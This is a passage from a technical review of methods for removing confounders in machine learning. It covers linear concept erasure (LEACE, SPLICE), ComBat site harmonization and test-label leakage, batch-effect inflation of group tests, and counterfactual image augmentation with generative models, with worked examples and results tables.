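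Whitening, which makes the features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, removes this preference. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points without information about backgrounds. It made no significant difference on a text benchmark where the shortcut was negation words. Subtracting a confounder's contribution should also weaken the preference, because it removes the variance the confounder adds.

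### Erasing the confounder instead

Linear concept erasure also edits a network's features, but it does not need the confounder's value for new cases. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derive the smallest linear edit after which no linear classifier can predict a concept such as gender. They prove that this is equivalent to making every feature's covariance with the concept zero. The edited features are

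X − K⁺·Π·K·(X − E[X])

where K whitens the features, K⁺ reverses the whitening, and Π projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the concept.

For a single standardised confounder and centred features, this reduces to

X − Cov(X, A)·Â/ρ²

where Â is the best linear prediction of A from the features and ρ² is the share of A's variance that it explains. Residualization subtracts Cov(X, A)·A. LEACE therefore resembles residualization with an age estimated from the features, and it too removes part of the outcome's effect in an anticausal task.

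Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to limit this loss. Their method, SPLICE, finds the smallest linear edit P that satisfies two conditions:

P·Cov(X, A) = 0 and P·Cov(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y)

The solution is P = K⁺·V·(UᵀV)⁻¹·Uᵀ·K, where the columns of U span the whitened directions that do not covary with A, and the columns of V span the directions that covary with Y, plus those unrelated to both A and Y. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives LEACE and SPLICE, which it calls SPLINCE, as special cases of a broader framework. It notes that preserving only the size of the covariance with Y would be a weaker condition than preserving the whole vector.

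In confounded data, Cov(X, Y) includes the spurious association, so SPLICE preserves that too. For example, we can add a second feature to the original linear tremor example, a wrinkle score that depends only on age: X₂ = 0.8·A + noise, with variance 1. The only linear combination of the two features that is uncorrelated with age is X − 0.875·X₂, up to scale, which equals the residualized tremor plus noise from the wrinkle score.

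| Tremor feature | Covariance with severity | Variance | Error at hospital 1 | Error at hospital 2 | Needs a new patient's age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.583 | 0.583 | Yes |
| Residualized with the training coefficient | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.799 | 0.489 | Yes |
| LEACE | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.870 | 0.636 | No |
| SPLICE | 0.74 | 4.20 | 0.870 | 0.636 | No |
| X − 0.5·X₂ | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.638 | 0.638 | No |

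SPLICE keeps the covariance at 0.74 by scaling up the remaining combination, including its noise, so a refitted predictor does no better than with LEACE. Holstege and colleagues prove that, in general, methods that erase the same directions lead to the same predictions if the analyst refits a linear classifier without a penalty. The choice of method matters if the analyst refits with a penalty or leaves the output layer unchanged.

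The method in the last row of the table cancels only age's direct effect, estimated from a regression on both age and severity. Its result, like the counterfactual feature, does not depend on age when severity is fixed. The method works for patients whose age is unknown, but only because the wrinkle score can substitute for age, and it adds some noise.

In experiments, erasure has reduced bias with a modest loss of accuracy. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from a language model's features for short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. A summary measure of the gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited features raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent but also widened the gap to 0.158. LEACE does not guarantee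 a small gap because it removes the overall association with gender, not the association within each profession.

Holstege and colleagues varied how strongly gender was linked to being a professor in the training biographies, refitted the classifier with a penalty, and tested it on data without the link. As the link grew stronger, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE, both overall and in the worst-performing group.

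They also edited the last layer of Llama language models without retraining them. The aim was to reduce the influence of stereotypes about professions on the choice between "he" and "she", while keeping factual information such as the gender of "waitress". The table shows how many times the odds of "he" rise with each one-point increase in a profession's stereotype or factual score:

| Model and edit | Stereotype score | Factual score |
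|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |
| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B, SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual information than LEACE in both models. In Llama 2 7B it raised the factual effect well above its original level, possibly through the same stretching as in the tremor example. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the covariance can distort the features, and that they have no theory of when doing so helps.

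Both erasure methods leave non-linear traces of the concept. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is infeasible to hide a concept from every non-linear learner without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

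## Site effects in medical data and the need for outcome labels

Few hospitals see enough patients to train a good predictor on their own, so researchers pool data from several. But measurements differ between scanners, even when the scanners come from the same manufacturer and use the same settings. The site is then a confounder if the hospitals also differ in their mix of patients, for example because one contributed mostly people with dementia and another mostly healthy volunteers. Removing differences between sites from pooled data is called harmonization.

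### ComBat's shift and scale

The standard harmonization method is ComBat. Johnson, Li and Rabinovic developed it in 2007 for gene expression data, which laboratories process in batches, and neuroimaging researchers later adopted it. For one feature of person j at site i, the model is

X_ij = α + C_ij·β + γ_i + δ_i·ε_ij

Here α is the feature's baseline level, C_ij holds the covariates whose effects the analyst wants to preserve, such as age and sex, and ε_ij is noise. Each site has a shift, γ_i, and a scale, δ_i, which makes its measurements more or less noisy. ComBat estimates these quantities and computes the harmonized value

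X*_ij = α + C_ij·β + (X_ij − α − C_ij·β − γ_i) / δ_i

The shifts average to zero across everyone in the dataset, so X* estimates what a typical site would have measured. Because a small site's data give unreliable estimates of its shift and scale, ComBat pulls each feature's estimates towards the site's average across all features.

Researchers are still extending the method. ComBat-GAM, implemented in the neuroHarmonize software, allows covariates to have nonlinear effects. *Spatially-informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction* (Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu, 2026) models how scanner effects vary across an image.

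The scale correction can remove real differences between people. If a brain measure varies more among men than among women, a site with mostly men gets a larger δ_i, and ComBat wrongly compresses its values. Gardner, Shinohara and colleagues (2025) therefore let the variance depend on the covariates too in *ComBatLS*. They tested this by randomly assigning 28,619 people from UK Biobank to three artificial sites with male-to-female ratios of 1:1, 1:4 and 4:1. There were no site effects to remove, so an ideal method would have changed nothing. ComBatLS reproduced people's original percentile scores more accurately than the older versions.

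### When the outcome cancels

Suppose the feature is the thickness of one region of the cortex, which averages 2.5 mm in healthy people and 2.3 mm in patients. Hospital 1 contributed 100 patients and 10 healthy people, and hospital 2 contributed 10 patients and 100 healthy people. Hospital 1's scanner reads 0.05 mm too high, and hospital 2's reads 0.05 mm too low.

If the analyst does not preserve the diagnosis, ComBat estimates the shifts from the hospitals' averages. The average is 2.37 mm at hospital 1, where most people are patients, and 2.43 mm at hospital 2. ComBat would therefore raise the values from hospital 1, although its scanner already reads too high. Afterwards, patients and healthy people would differ by only 0.07 mm on average, a third of the true difference. This is residualization on the site, and it removes part of the outcome's effect, as residualization on age did.

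If the analyst includes the diagnosis, Y, among the preserved covariates, ComBat instead compares people with the same diagnosis across hospitals. In a version that corrects only the shift, δ_i is 1 and

X* = α + β·Y + (X − α − β·Y − γ_i) = X − γ_i

This subtraction is the same as in the counterfactual method, with site in place of age, so only the training cases need diagnoses. A new person at hospital 1 with a recorded thickness of 2.45 mm gets a harmonized value of 2.40 mm, whether healthy or ill.

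With the scale correction, rearranging ComBat's formula gives

X* = α + (X − α − γ_i)/δ_i + β·Y·(1 − 1/δ_i)

The last term contains the outcome. If δ_i is 1.25 at hospital 1, the same person's harmonized value is 2.38 mm if they are a patient and 2.42 mm if they are healthy. A doctor diagnosing this person cannot know which value to use. A researcher who harmonizes test cases with their true diagnoses can compute the right value, but this puts the diagnosis into the features, which is label leakage because the diagnosis would not be available in real use.

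Recovering a person's noise term requires knowing the diagnosis because ComBat assumes that a site scales the noise but not the effect of the disease. If a scanner instead scaled all differences between people equally, including those due to disease, the correct value would be α + (X − α − γ_i)/δ_i, which does not include the diagnosis.

An analyst can also correct only the shifts between scanners and leave the scale uncorrected. *Genetic and brain similarity independently predict childhood anthropometrics and neighborhood socioeconomic conditions* uses such a model for 28 scanners and preserves all of the study's outcome measures. Test labels do not leak when the analyst applies this correction, but they can leak if the analyst used them to estimate the shifts.

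*Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* examines this leak with simulations and scans of 1,740 healthy people from 36 sites. Harmonizing the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets made predictors look better than they were. In the simulations, the problem was worse when sites had few people. The remedy is to estimate the harmonization from the training data alone, as *Early detection of Alzheimer's disease via multimodal MRI and machine learning* does. The scale correction would still lack the label.

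### Harmonization with and without test labels

*Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2024) measured how much these choices matter. The main experiment, whose final version appeared in 2026, predicted the ages of healthy people from 3,747 measurements of grey matter. To link site and age, the researchers took 118 people from each of four sites, with age ranges of 19–26, 27–40, 41–60 and 61–79. To remove the link, they used 788 people from three sites with the same spread of ages.

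They also predicted sex, using 295 people from each of two sites. In the linked version, 5 per cent of the people at one site and 95 per cent at the other were women. The table shows the mean absolute error for age, in years, and the AUROC for sex. All the harmonized versions used neuroHarmonize.

| Treatment of the data | Age, linked to site | Age, not linked | Sex, linked to site | Sex, not linked |
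|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmonization | 6.20 | 6.31 | 0.969 | 0.918 |
| Outcome not preserved | 15.93 | 6.04 | 0.703 | 0.919 |
| Outcome preserved, with true test labels | 4.28 | 6.15 | 0.967 | 0.918 |
| Everything harmonized before splitting | 3.82 | 6.03 | 0.975 | 0.913 |
| PrettYharmonize | 4.12 | 6.31 | 0.968 | 0.921 |

When site and age were linked, harmonization that did not preserve age removed nearly all information about it, and the predictor predicted the overall average for everyone. The theory of residualization implies this result, since site explains about 94 per cent of the variance in age in these data. When site and outcome were not linked, harmonization made little difference, whether or not it preserved the outcome.

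PrettYharmonize, which Nieto and colleagues propose, avoids true test labels by trying every possible one:

1. Set aside part of the training data. Fit the harmonization to the rest, preserving the outcome, and train a predictor on the harmonized values.
2. Harmonize each case that was set aside once for every possible outcome, and record the prediction each time. For a continuous outcome such as age, use evenly spaced values.
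3. Repeat this until every training case has a set of predictions, then train a second model to predict the true outcome from them.
4. For a new case, compute the same set of predictions and give them to the second model.

In the cortical thickness example, the predictor would receive 2.38 mm and then 2.42 mm for the new person at hospital 1. Nieto and colleagues expect the second model to learn from the subtle differences between data harmonized with correct and incorrect labels.

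### Does the site give the age away?

Because the sites' age ranges don't overlap, knowing where a scan came from is enough to estimate the person's age. Nieto and colleagues report the average and standard deviation of age at each of the four sites. Based on these figures, predicting the site's average age for everyone scanned there, without looking at any scan, would give a mean absolute error of at most 4.16 years and an R² of 0.94. PrettYharmonize had an error of 4.12 years and an R² of 0.92, and both leaking methods also had an R² below 0.94. Their improvement over unharmonized data could therefore come entirely from information about the site.

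ComBat's formula shows one way this can happen. Changing the pretended diagnosis from healthy to ill changes a harmonized feature by β·(1 − 1/δ_i), which is the same for everyone at a site. In the example, this change is −0.04 mm at hospital 1. If δ_i is 0.8 at hospital 2, it is +0.05 mm there. With a linear predictor, the gap between the two predictions is also the same for everyone at a site (for logistic regression, this holds for the log-odds), so it depends on the hospital and not on the individual patient. The second model therefore receives an ordinary prediction plus a site marker, and it can learn which outcomes are common at each site. Nieto and colleagues used linear models for all their experiments on real data.

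The results for intensive care patients fit this explanation. The task was to predict from blood tests whether patients with sepsis would leave hospital alive. In the version of the data that linked outcome to hospital, all but one of the patients at each of ten hospitals had survived, and all but one at each of ten others had died. PrettYharmonize had an AUROC of 0.86 on these data, but 0.71 when half of the patients at every hospital had survived. The difference may have other causes, since the linked version also had more patients, but a predictor that didn't use the site should have scored about the same on both.

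A benchmark with simulated brain measurements gives better evidence that PrettYharmonize removes site effects. In four of its datasets, site effects were the only link between features and outcome. A random forest's accuracy on these datasets, averaged over the two classes, was 75 to 83 per cent without harmonization and 52 to 59 per cent with PrettYharmonize, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In four other datasets, which had no site effects, PrettYharmonize preserved almost all of the real signal. But the benchmark had only 18 features and about 1,000 cases per dataset. Its first-stage predictor was also a random forest, for which the gap between predictions can vary within a site.

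Nieto and colleagues acknowledge that further research is needed to separate the benefits of harmonization from those of combining two models. In their experiments where site was linked to age or diagnosis, the link was the same in the training and test data, so the results cannot show how much of the gain would remain without that link.

### Imputing the outcome, or doing without it

Another approach is to predict the missing label and harmonize with the prediction. Hornung, Boulesteix and Causeur (2016), in *Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment*, did this for gene expression data with two classes. Their method, FAbatch, corrects each batch's shift and scale and also removes hidden factors that make genes vary together within a batch. Some of this shared variation comes from the outcome, so FAbatch first subtracts an expected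 value from each standardised measurement:

(1 − π)·μ₁ + π·μ₂

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class averages and π is the predicted probability that the case belongs to class 2. The prediction comes from a logistic regression trained on the other batches where possible. New cases therefore need no labels, although FAbatch does need several cases from a new batch at once.

Hornung and colleagues had a second reason for not using true labels, even in training data. The averages of two classes in a sample tend to be further apart than the true averages, especially when the true difference is small. Removing variation around these sample averages makes the classes look easier to separate than they are.

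Hillman, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to brain imaging in *Imputation-Based Harmonization Mitigates Site Effects Without Data Leakage in Machine Learning Studies*. They argue that existing ways of combining harmonization with machine learning leak data, leave site effects in the test data or weaken real biological associations. Their method, MIRTH, harmonizes test cases with imputed outcomes. It is named after multiple imputation, which generally fills in a missing value several times with different plausible values so that the results reflect the uncertainty. In simulations and on brain volumes from two studies of ageing and Alzheimer's disease, MIRTH predicted accurately without the inflated performance that leakage causes when outcomes are unevenly spread across sites.

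If the model that imputes a diagnosis uses the site, or features that still contain site effects, it will tend to label people at hospital 1 as patients. The scale correction then carries that tendency into the harmonized features.

Estimating the site effects from healthy people only, as Dukart and colleagues did for age, avoids imputation. *Effect of data harmonization of multicentric dataset in ASD/TD classification* describes fitting neuroHarmonize to people without autism and applying the result to everyone. In the ComBat model, a patient's harmonized value is then α + β/δ_i + ε. Computing this value requires no label, but the disease effect appears smaller than it is at noisy sites and larger at precise ones, unless the scanners scale the effect along with the noise. Each site also has to contribute enough healthy people.

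A scanner at a new hospital also introduces its own shift, which the training data do not contain, whereas age's effect on a tremor may carry over from one hospital to another. *Distributed Harmonization* notes that ComBat cannot correct data from an unseen site without refitting. *A generalizable normative deep autoencoder for brain morphological anomaly detection* therefore uses a version of ComBat to align scans from new sites with its training set.

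If the diagnoses at a new hospital are unknown, its average reflects both the scanner and the mix of patients. Suppose a third hospital's average thickness is 2.45 mm. Matching this to the training average of 2.40 mm would subtract 0.05 mm. But if the hospital knows that 40 per cent of the people it scans are patients, the expected average is 2.42 mm and the scanner's shift is only 0.03 mm. Nieto and colleagues mention the more direct solution of scanning the same volunteers or test objects at every site. This separates the scanner's effect from that of the patient mix, but it is expensive, and equipment changes over time.

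### Exaggerated confidence in group differences

Many studies harmonize data to compare groups, not to train a predictor. *A multi-site study on sex differences in cortical thickness in non-demented Parkinson's disease*, for example, applies ComBat to data from four centres while preserving the effects of diagnosis, sex, age and education, then tests the harmonized values for differences by diagnosis and sex. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, warn that such tests can greatly overstate confidence in group differences when the groups are unevenly spread across sites or batches.

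The correction subtracts an estimate of each batch's shift, so a harmonized value contains the error in that estimate:

X* = α + β·Y + (γ_i − γ̂_i) + ε

Harmonized values from the same batch share the same error. These errors cancel in the comparison between patients and healthy people if every batch has the same proportions of each, but if most of the patients are in one batch, its error looks like an effect of the disease. The estimated group difference is still right on average, but a later test that treats the harmonized values as independent underestimates the uncertainty in that difference.

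For two groups, Nygaard and colleagues express this as an effective sample size. A batch with n_A cases from one group and n_B from the other contributes

ν_i = 1 / (1/n_A + 1/n_B)

and the sum over batches, ν, measures how much the data reveal about the group difference. A test that ignores batches uses ν₀, the same formula applied to the total numbers. In the cortical thickness example, each hospital contributes 1/(1/100 + 1/10) = 9.1, so ν is 18.2, while ν₀ is 55. The test treats the data as three times as informative as they are. If the disease had no effect at all, a test at the 5 per cent level would find one about 26 per cent of the time. More people would not help, because ν and ν₀ grow together.

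The ratio ν/ν₀ equals 1 − R², which is also the factor by which residualization shrinks the group difference. Preserving the diagnosis avoids this shrinkage but leaves only a third of the apparent information.

Nygaard and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version. It had 34 samples treated with the original and 11 with the generic, and several of the 17 batches contained only one of the two. After ComBat, set to preserve treatment differences, 2,011 genes appeared to differ. When the researchers instead included the batches in the statistical test, only 11 did. In a less unbalanced experiment, 1,003 measurements were significant with ComBat and 377 with the batches in the test. The researchers recommend spreading groups evenly across batches or, failing that, accounting for batches in the final analysis.

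Johnson, who had co-developed ComBat, replied with Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation*. They accept the objection but propose keeping ComBat and correcting the later test. ComBat's adjustment makes the values correlated, and the analyst can calculate the correlations from the numbers of cases in each group and batch. Their method, ComBat+Cor, uses a regression that accounts for these correlations.

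One simulation generated 57 samples with the uneven design of a bladder cancer study. At the 5 per cent significance level, ComBat wrongly flagged 18.3 per cent of the genes that did not differ between groups, compared with 4.8 per cent for ComBat+Cor. ComBat found 99.6 per cent of the real differences and ComBat+Cor found 98.6 per cent. In the multiple sclerosis data, ComBat+Cor found no significant genes.

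Li and colleagues also showed that the error does not always go in the direction that Nygaard and colleagues described. When the batches differed greatly in variance, ComBat flagged only 3.4 per cent of the unaffected genes, while a test that included the batches flagged 8.1 per cent. ComBat+Cor was too cautious in this case and missed more real differences. Li and colleagues recommend ordinary ComBat for balanced designs.

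A predictor uses the same harmonized features, although it does not depend on significance tests. The shared error (γ_i − γ̂_i) is also present in the features of new people scanned at the same site, so each feature still carries a little information about the site. As with the small-sample errors in the age coefficients, a predictor can combine this information across many features to guess the site well.

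## Counterfactual images and text made by generative models

The corrections described so far subtract an estimated amount from a measurement or from a network's features. Raw pixels have no such amount to subtract, because changing a man's hair from dark to blond alters thousands of pixels in ways that depend on the light and the haircut. Generative models, which are networks that produce images or text, can make this kind of change directly. In counterfactual data augmentation, researchers use these models to edit training examples, add the edited copies to the training data and train an ordinary classifier on the enlarged set. They usually do not edit the new inputs the trained classifier receives.

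The classifier therefore has to learn to ignore the confounder in new inputs. A network can do this if the cause and the confounder are separately visible, like the shape and colour of a digit, but not if the input is a single tremor score, because it cannot separate age's contribution from the rest of the score.

### Editing the confounder or the cause

There are two ways to break the association. One edit changes the confounding attribute and keeps the label, for example by recolouring a digit. The other changes the attribute that determines the label, and the label with it, for example by turning a 3 into an 8 of the same colour. Suppose 200 digits are equally divided between low and high, and 98 per cent have the colour that matches their class:

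| Images | Red, high | Green, high | Red, low | Green, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 98 | 2 | 2 | 98 |
| Copies with a new colour and the old label | 2 | 98 | 98 | 2 |
| Copies with a new shape and a new label | 2 | 98 | 98 | 2 |

Either set of copies brings every combination to 100, so colour no longer predicts the class. If background and line thickness are also associated with the class, the first approach has to change all three attributes, while changing the shape breaks all three associations at once. But the generator then has to draw the shapes that the classifier must learn to recognise, so a badly drawn 8 can teach the classifier the wrong shape.

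### When an edit changes both attributes

The generator has to learn what "red" and "high" look like from the same confounded images as the classifier. Since nearly all high digits in those images are red, a generator asked for a high digit may also make it red.

When an edit changes both shape and colour, the harm depends on which one it was meant to change. If a request for a high digit turns a green 3 into a red 8, the label "high" is correct, but the copy is one more image in which colour matches class. If a quarter of the shape edits fail this way, colour still matches class in 62 per cent of the original and edited images combined. A failed colour edit is worse, because a request for red that turns the green 3 into a red 8 leaves the copy with the false label "low".

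Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, point out that generating counterfactual images becomes harder as confounding increases. For data with about 95 per cent confounding, they adapted CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate images from one group to another without matched pairs. They added training penalties that help it distinguish the attribute it should change from those it should preserve.

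An earlier method, counterfactual generative networks, builds the separation into the generator. One network draws the object's outline as a mask, a second draws a texture and a third draws a background, and the image is

mask × texture + (1 − mask) × background

Users can then combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Reddy and colleagues object that this method fixes the list of attributes in advance. It does not represent line thickness separately, for example, and it is computationally demanding because it requires several generators.

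### Which edits remove the confounding

*On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal diagram to analyse which edit to make. In the diagram, an image is a function of several factors, X = g(Z₀, Z₁, …, Zₙ). Z₀ is the factor that determines the label, such as a digit's shape, and the others might be its colour and background. No factor causes another, but unrecorded variables influence several of them. Colour meets Chaibub Neto's definition of a confounder because it affects the image and is linked to the label through these variables.

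To measure the confounding between two factors, they start from

I(Zᵢ → Zⱼ) = E[log( p(Zᵢ | Zⱼ) / p(Zᵢ | do(Zⱼ)) )]

This expression compares the distribution of Zᵢ among images observed to have a given value of Zⱼ with the distribution Zᵢ would have if someone set Zⱼ to that value. Setting one factor has no effect on another here, so the denominator is p(Zᵢ). The expression then equals the mutual information of the two factors, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Reddy and colleagues add the values for both directions, so their measure is twice the mutual information. For the 200 original digits, the mutual information between colour and class is 0.86 bits out of a possible 1.

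Reddy and colleagues prove that the measure is zero in generated images if the generator sets Z₀, all the factors confounded with Z₀, or both independently of the unrecorded variables. Because setting Z₀ alone is enough, they criticise counterfactual generative networks for intervening on every factor, which is more work than the problem requires.

The proof covers the generated images, but the classifier also trains on the originals. If the generator draws new shapes at random, colour matches class in half of the generated images and 98 per cent of the originals, or 74 per cent of an equal mixture. The generated images have to reverse the association to remove it from the mixture, as in the table of 200 digits.

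The analysis also covers standard augmentation methods that manipulate the finished image. CutMix pastes in a patch from another image, and AugMix blends several distorted versions of the same image. Reddy and colleagues treat these as interventions on X itself, which remove all the arrows into X, including the one from the true cause. They expect this to make the cause harder to learn, but a mildly distorted 7 still looks like a 7 because of its shape. Their other objection, that a pasted patch keeps its original combination of shape and colour, is more convincing.

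### Whether the data determine the right edit

Editing a real image follows Pearl's three steps. The generator recovers the image's factors, changes one of them, and regenerates the image. This works only if the factors it recovers correspond to the real ones.

Reddy and colleagues state this requirement as a definition of identifiability. A trained generator represents each image by an internal code. The counterfactual is identifiable if an invertible function maps these codes to the true factors, so that changing Zᵢ in the mapped code, mapping back and generating the image gives the same result as changing Zᵢ in the real process.

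Training may not produce a generator that meets the definition. If every high digit were red and every low digit green, a generator with a single code for "red and high" could reproduce all the training images, and no one could detect the mistake from the data. Reddy and colleagues avoided this problem by training their generators only on the part of the training data without the spurious correlation. Their method therefore requires training data with some exceptions to the correlation.

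They tested it on three sets of altered handwritten digits and on celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise hair colour and sex was the confounder. In the digit sets, the correlation between digit and colour was 0.95, or digit, colour and background formed a fixed combination in 95 per cent of images, or the same was true of textures. The test data had no such associations. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

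| Training data | Factor changed | Digit colour | Digit and background colour | Textures | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | None | 69.8 | 50.1 | 41.8 | 91.2 |
| Exceptions repeated | None | 75.4 | 57.4 | 45.5 | 92.6 |
| AugMix | Whole image | 73.0 | 54.1 | 36.6 | 91.1 |
| CutMix | Whole image | 43.7 | 32.0 | 16.6 | 91.1 |
| Counterfactual generative network | Cause and confounders | 42.2 | 47.5 | 43.8 | 72.9 |
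| CycleGAN | Confounders | 68.8 | 46.3 | 34.7 | 90.5 |
| Conditional GAN | Cause | 61.3 | 41.0 | 17.5 | 90.8 |
| Conditional diffusion model | Cause | 80.3 | 73.8 | 62.7 | 94.7 |

The last two rows change the same factor but use different generators. A GAN is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, while a diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps. The diffusion model gave the highest accuracy in every column, but the GAN gave lower accuracy than no augmentation. The quality of the generator therefore matters a great deal. The experiment is weaker evidence about which factor to change, because the generator also differed between factors.

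Repeating the exceptions, without a generator, worked better than every generator except the diffusion model. AugMix also improved on the original data in two of the three digit sets, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AugMix cuts the link between shape and image.

### Letting a teacher judge the edits

All these methods require someone to name the attributes in advance. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use the classifier's own mistakes to find the confounder. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, works as follows:

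1. Train a classifier on the confounded images.
2. For each image, use a diffusion model to find a small, realistic change that makes the classifier switch to another class.
3. Show the original and the edited image to a teacher, who decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
4. If it has not, add the edited image to the training data with its original label.
5. Retrain the classifier, and repeat.

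Suppose a classifier recognises smiles by a copyright tag that appears mostly on smiling faces. The diffusion model removes the tag and the classifier switches to "not smiling", but the teacher still labels the person as smiling. The edited image goes into the training data as a smile without a tag.

Nobody has to record the confounder for the training images or for new ones, but the teacher must be able to identify what defines the class. In most of the experiments, the teacher was an "oracle", a second classifier trained on data without the artificial association. An oracle makes experiments repeatable, but anyone who had one could use it in place of the classifier they were trying to repair.

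Bender and colleagues used five datasets. In four of them, they used 1,000 images and set the correlation between class and confounder to 0.96, which means the two agree in 98 per cent of images when both values of each are equally common. The score is the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and confounder, so a classifier that relies entirely on the confounder scores 50 per cent.

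| Task | Confounder | Original classifier | Last layer retrained | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3 | 53.0 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumour in a tissue image | Hospital | 55.3 | 71.9 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Type of ovarian follicle | Follicle size | 65.9 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

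RR-ClArC penalises a network's sensitivity to the feature direction that corresponds to the confounder. Both RR-ClArC and last-layer retraining had perfect information about the confounder in every training image. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of privileged information, the confounder's values and an oracle's judgements.

The results depended on both the teacher's judgements and the generator. In a test on the squares with a weaker correlation of 0.6, a human teacher also improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance. With an older generator called ACE, the scores for squares and tumours did not improve, although the score for smiles was almost the same as with the researchers' own generator.

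It is hard to choose when to stop because validation images usually contain the same spurious association as the training images. Bender and colleagues instead measure the share of edits to validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. This share rises as the classifier comes to depend on the right feature.

The follicle images come from an industrial test of whether chemicals harm the ovaries of rats' offspring. The layers of cells around a follicle determine its type, but growing follicles are also usually larger, and size alone would classify 82 per cent of the 1,507 images correctly. This association comes from biology and may well hold in new animals. Small growing follicles make up 8 per cent of the images but a quarter of the score, so the score overstates the benefit for ordinary use. However, the test is meant to detect the effects of chemicals, and a classifier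 that relies on size would make errors if a chemical changed the size of follicles.

### Faster edits along single directions

The diffusion search in step 2 takes around 50 seconds per image. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, replaced it with a single calculation. A pretrained image network converts the picture into a vector z, and a dictionary supplies directions in that vector space, ideally one for each visible attribute. An edit moves the vector along one direction:

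z′ = z + δ·v

A diffusion model then generates the image that corresponds to z′. It uses a second code from the original image to preserve details such as pose and background.

This produced up to 64 images per second. Bender and Morik trained classifiers on data in which the confounder matched the class in 98 per cent of images, and tested them on 1,000 images in which all combinations of class and confounder were equally common. Accuracy rose from 51.1 to 91.9 per cent for the squares, but only from 74.3 to 78.3 per cent for blond hair.

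In October 2026 Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, published an extended version. It moves each attribute to the most extreme value found in a validation set, because smaller fixed steps barely changed the image and larger ones produced unrealistic pictures. They also added the tumour images, this time with a perfect match between hospital and label in the training data. The table shows how much of the gap between the original classifier's accuracy and 100 per cent each editing method closed:

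| Editing method | Squares | Blond hair | Tumours | Hair images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction per classifier | 0% | 5% | 13% | 15.6 |
| FastDiME, a faster search | 66% | 13% | 15% | 1.5 |
| SCE, the search used in 2025 | 91% | 23% | 22% | 0.02 |
| Dictionary of directions | 77% | 36% | 35% | 14.3 |

The method in the first row illustrates the problem of changing several attributes at once. It moves the image straight towards the other class, and for a classifier trained on confounded faces this direction mixes hair colour with sex and make-up. The dictionary separates these attributes, which probably explains much of its advantage on faces. Its lead on tumours is less certain, because its result varied by about 10 percentage points between runs and SCE had only one run.

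Hospital and disease matched perfectly in the tumour experiment's training images, so the confounded labels could not have supplied the information that distinguished them. That information came from the teacher, which was again an oracle that had learned from data without the perfect match. The result is therefore consistent with the argument about identifiability.

A dictionary also reduces the teacher's work, because a direction has the same meaning in every image. With 10 directions, 5 classifiers and 200 edits per direction, a teacher who labels whole directions makes 10 decisions instead of 10,000. On the squares, labelling directions worked as well as judging every image. For blond hair, it closed 21 per cent of the gap, compared with 33 per cent for judging every image in the same run, because the directions were less cleanly separated.

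Bender and colleagues also tested a potentially simpler alternative, deleting the confounder's direction from the pretrained network's features. For a linear classifier on those features, deletion closed 53 per cent of the gap on the squares and 23 per cent for blond hair, compared with 85 and 71 per cent for training on edited images. They explain that a large pretrained network encodes the same attribute in several directions, so deleting one leaves the others. LEACE instead edits the features so that no linear classifier can recover the attribute, so it would be a stronger baseline.

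The same tools can search for unknown confounders. The researchers rank the dictionary's directions by how often an edit along each one changes the real classifier's decision on the redrawn image. One classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars relied partly on a view along the rail tracks. Training on edited images raised its average accuracy across the four groups from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent. This is weak evidence that the training fixed the problem, because the classifier had misjudged only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Getting one more of those freight cars right would alone add 0.9 points to the average.

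### Chest X-rays with an artificial sex bias

Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, studied a harder case, in which the generator learns from the biased data and no teacher checks its output. The task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They selected training images so that sex was associated with disease. At a bias level of 0.95, for example, 95 per cent of the men were healthy and 95 per cent of the women had the disease. The test images kept their natural proportions.

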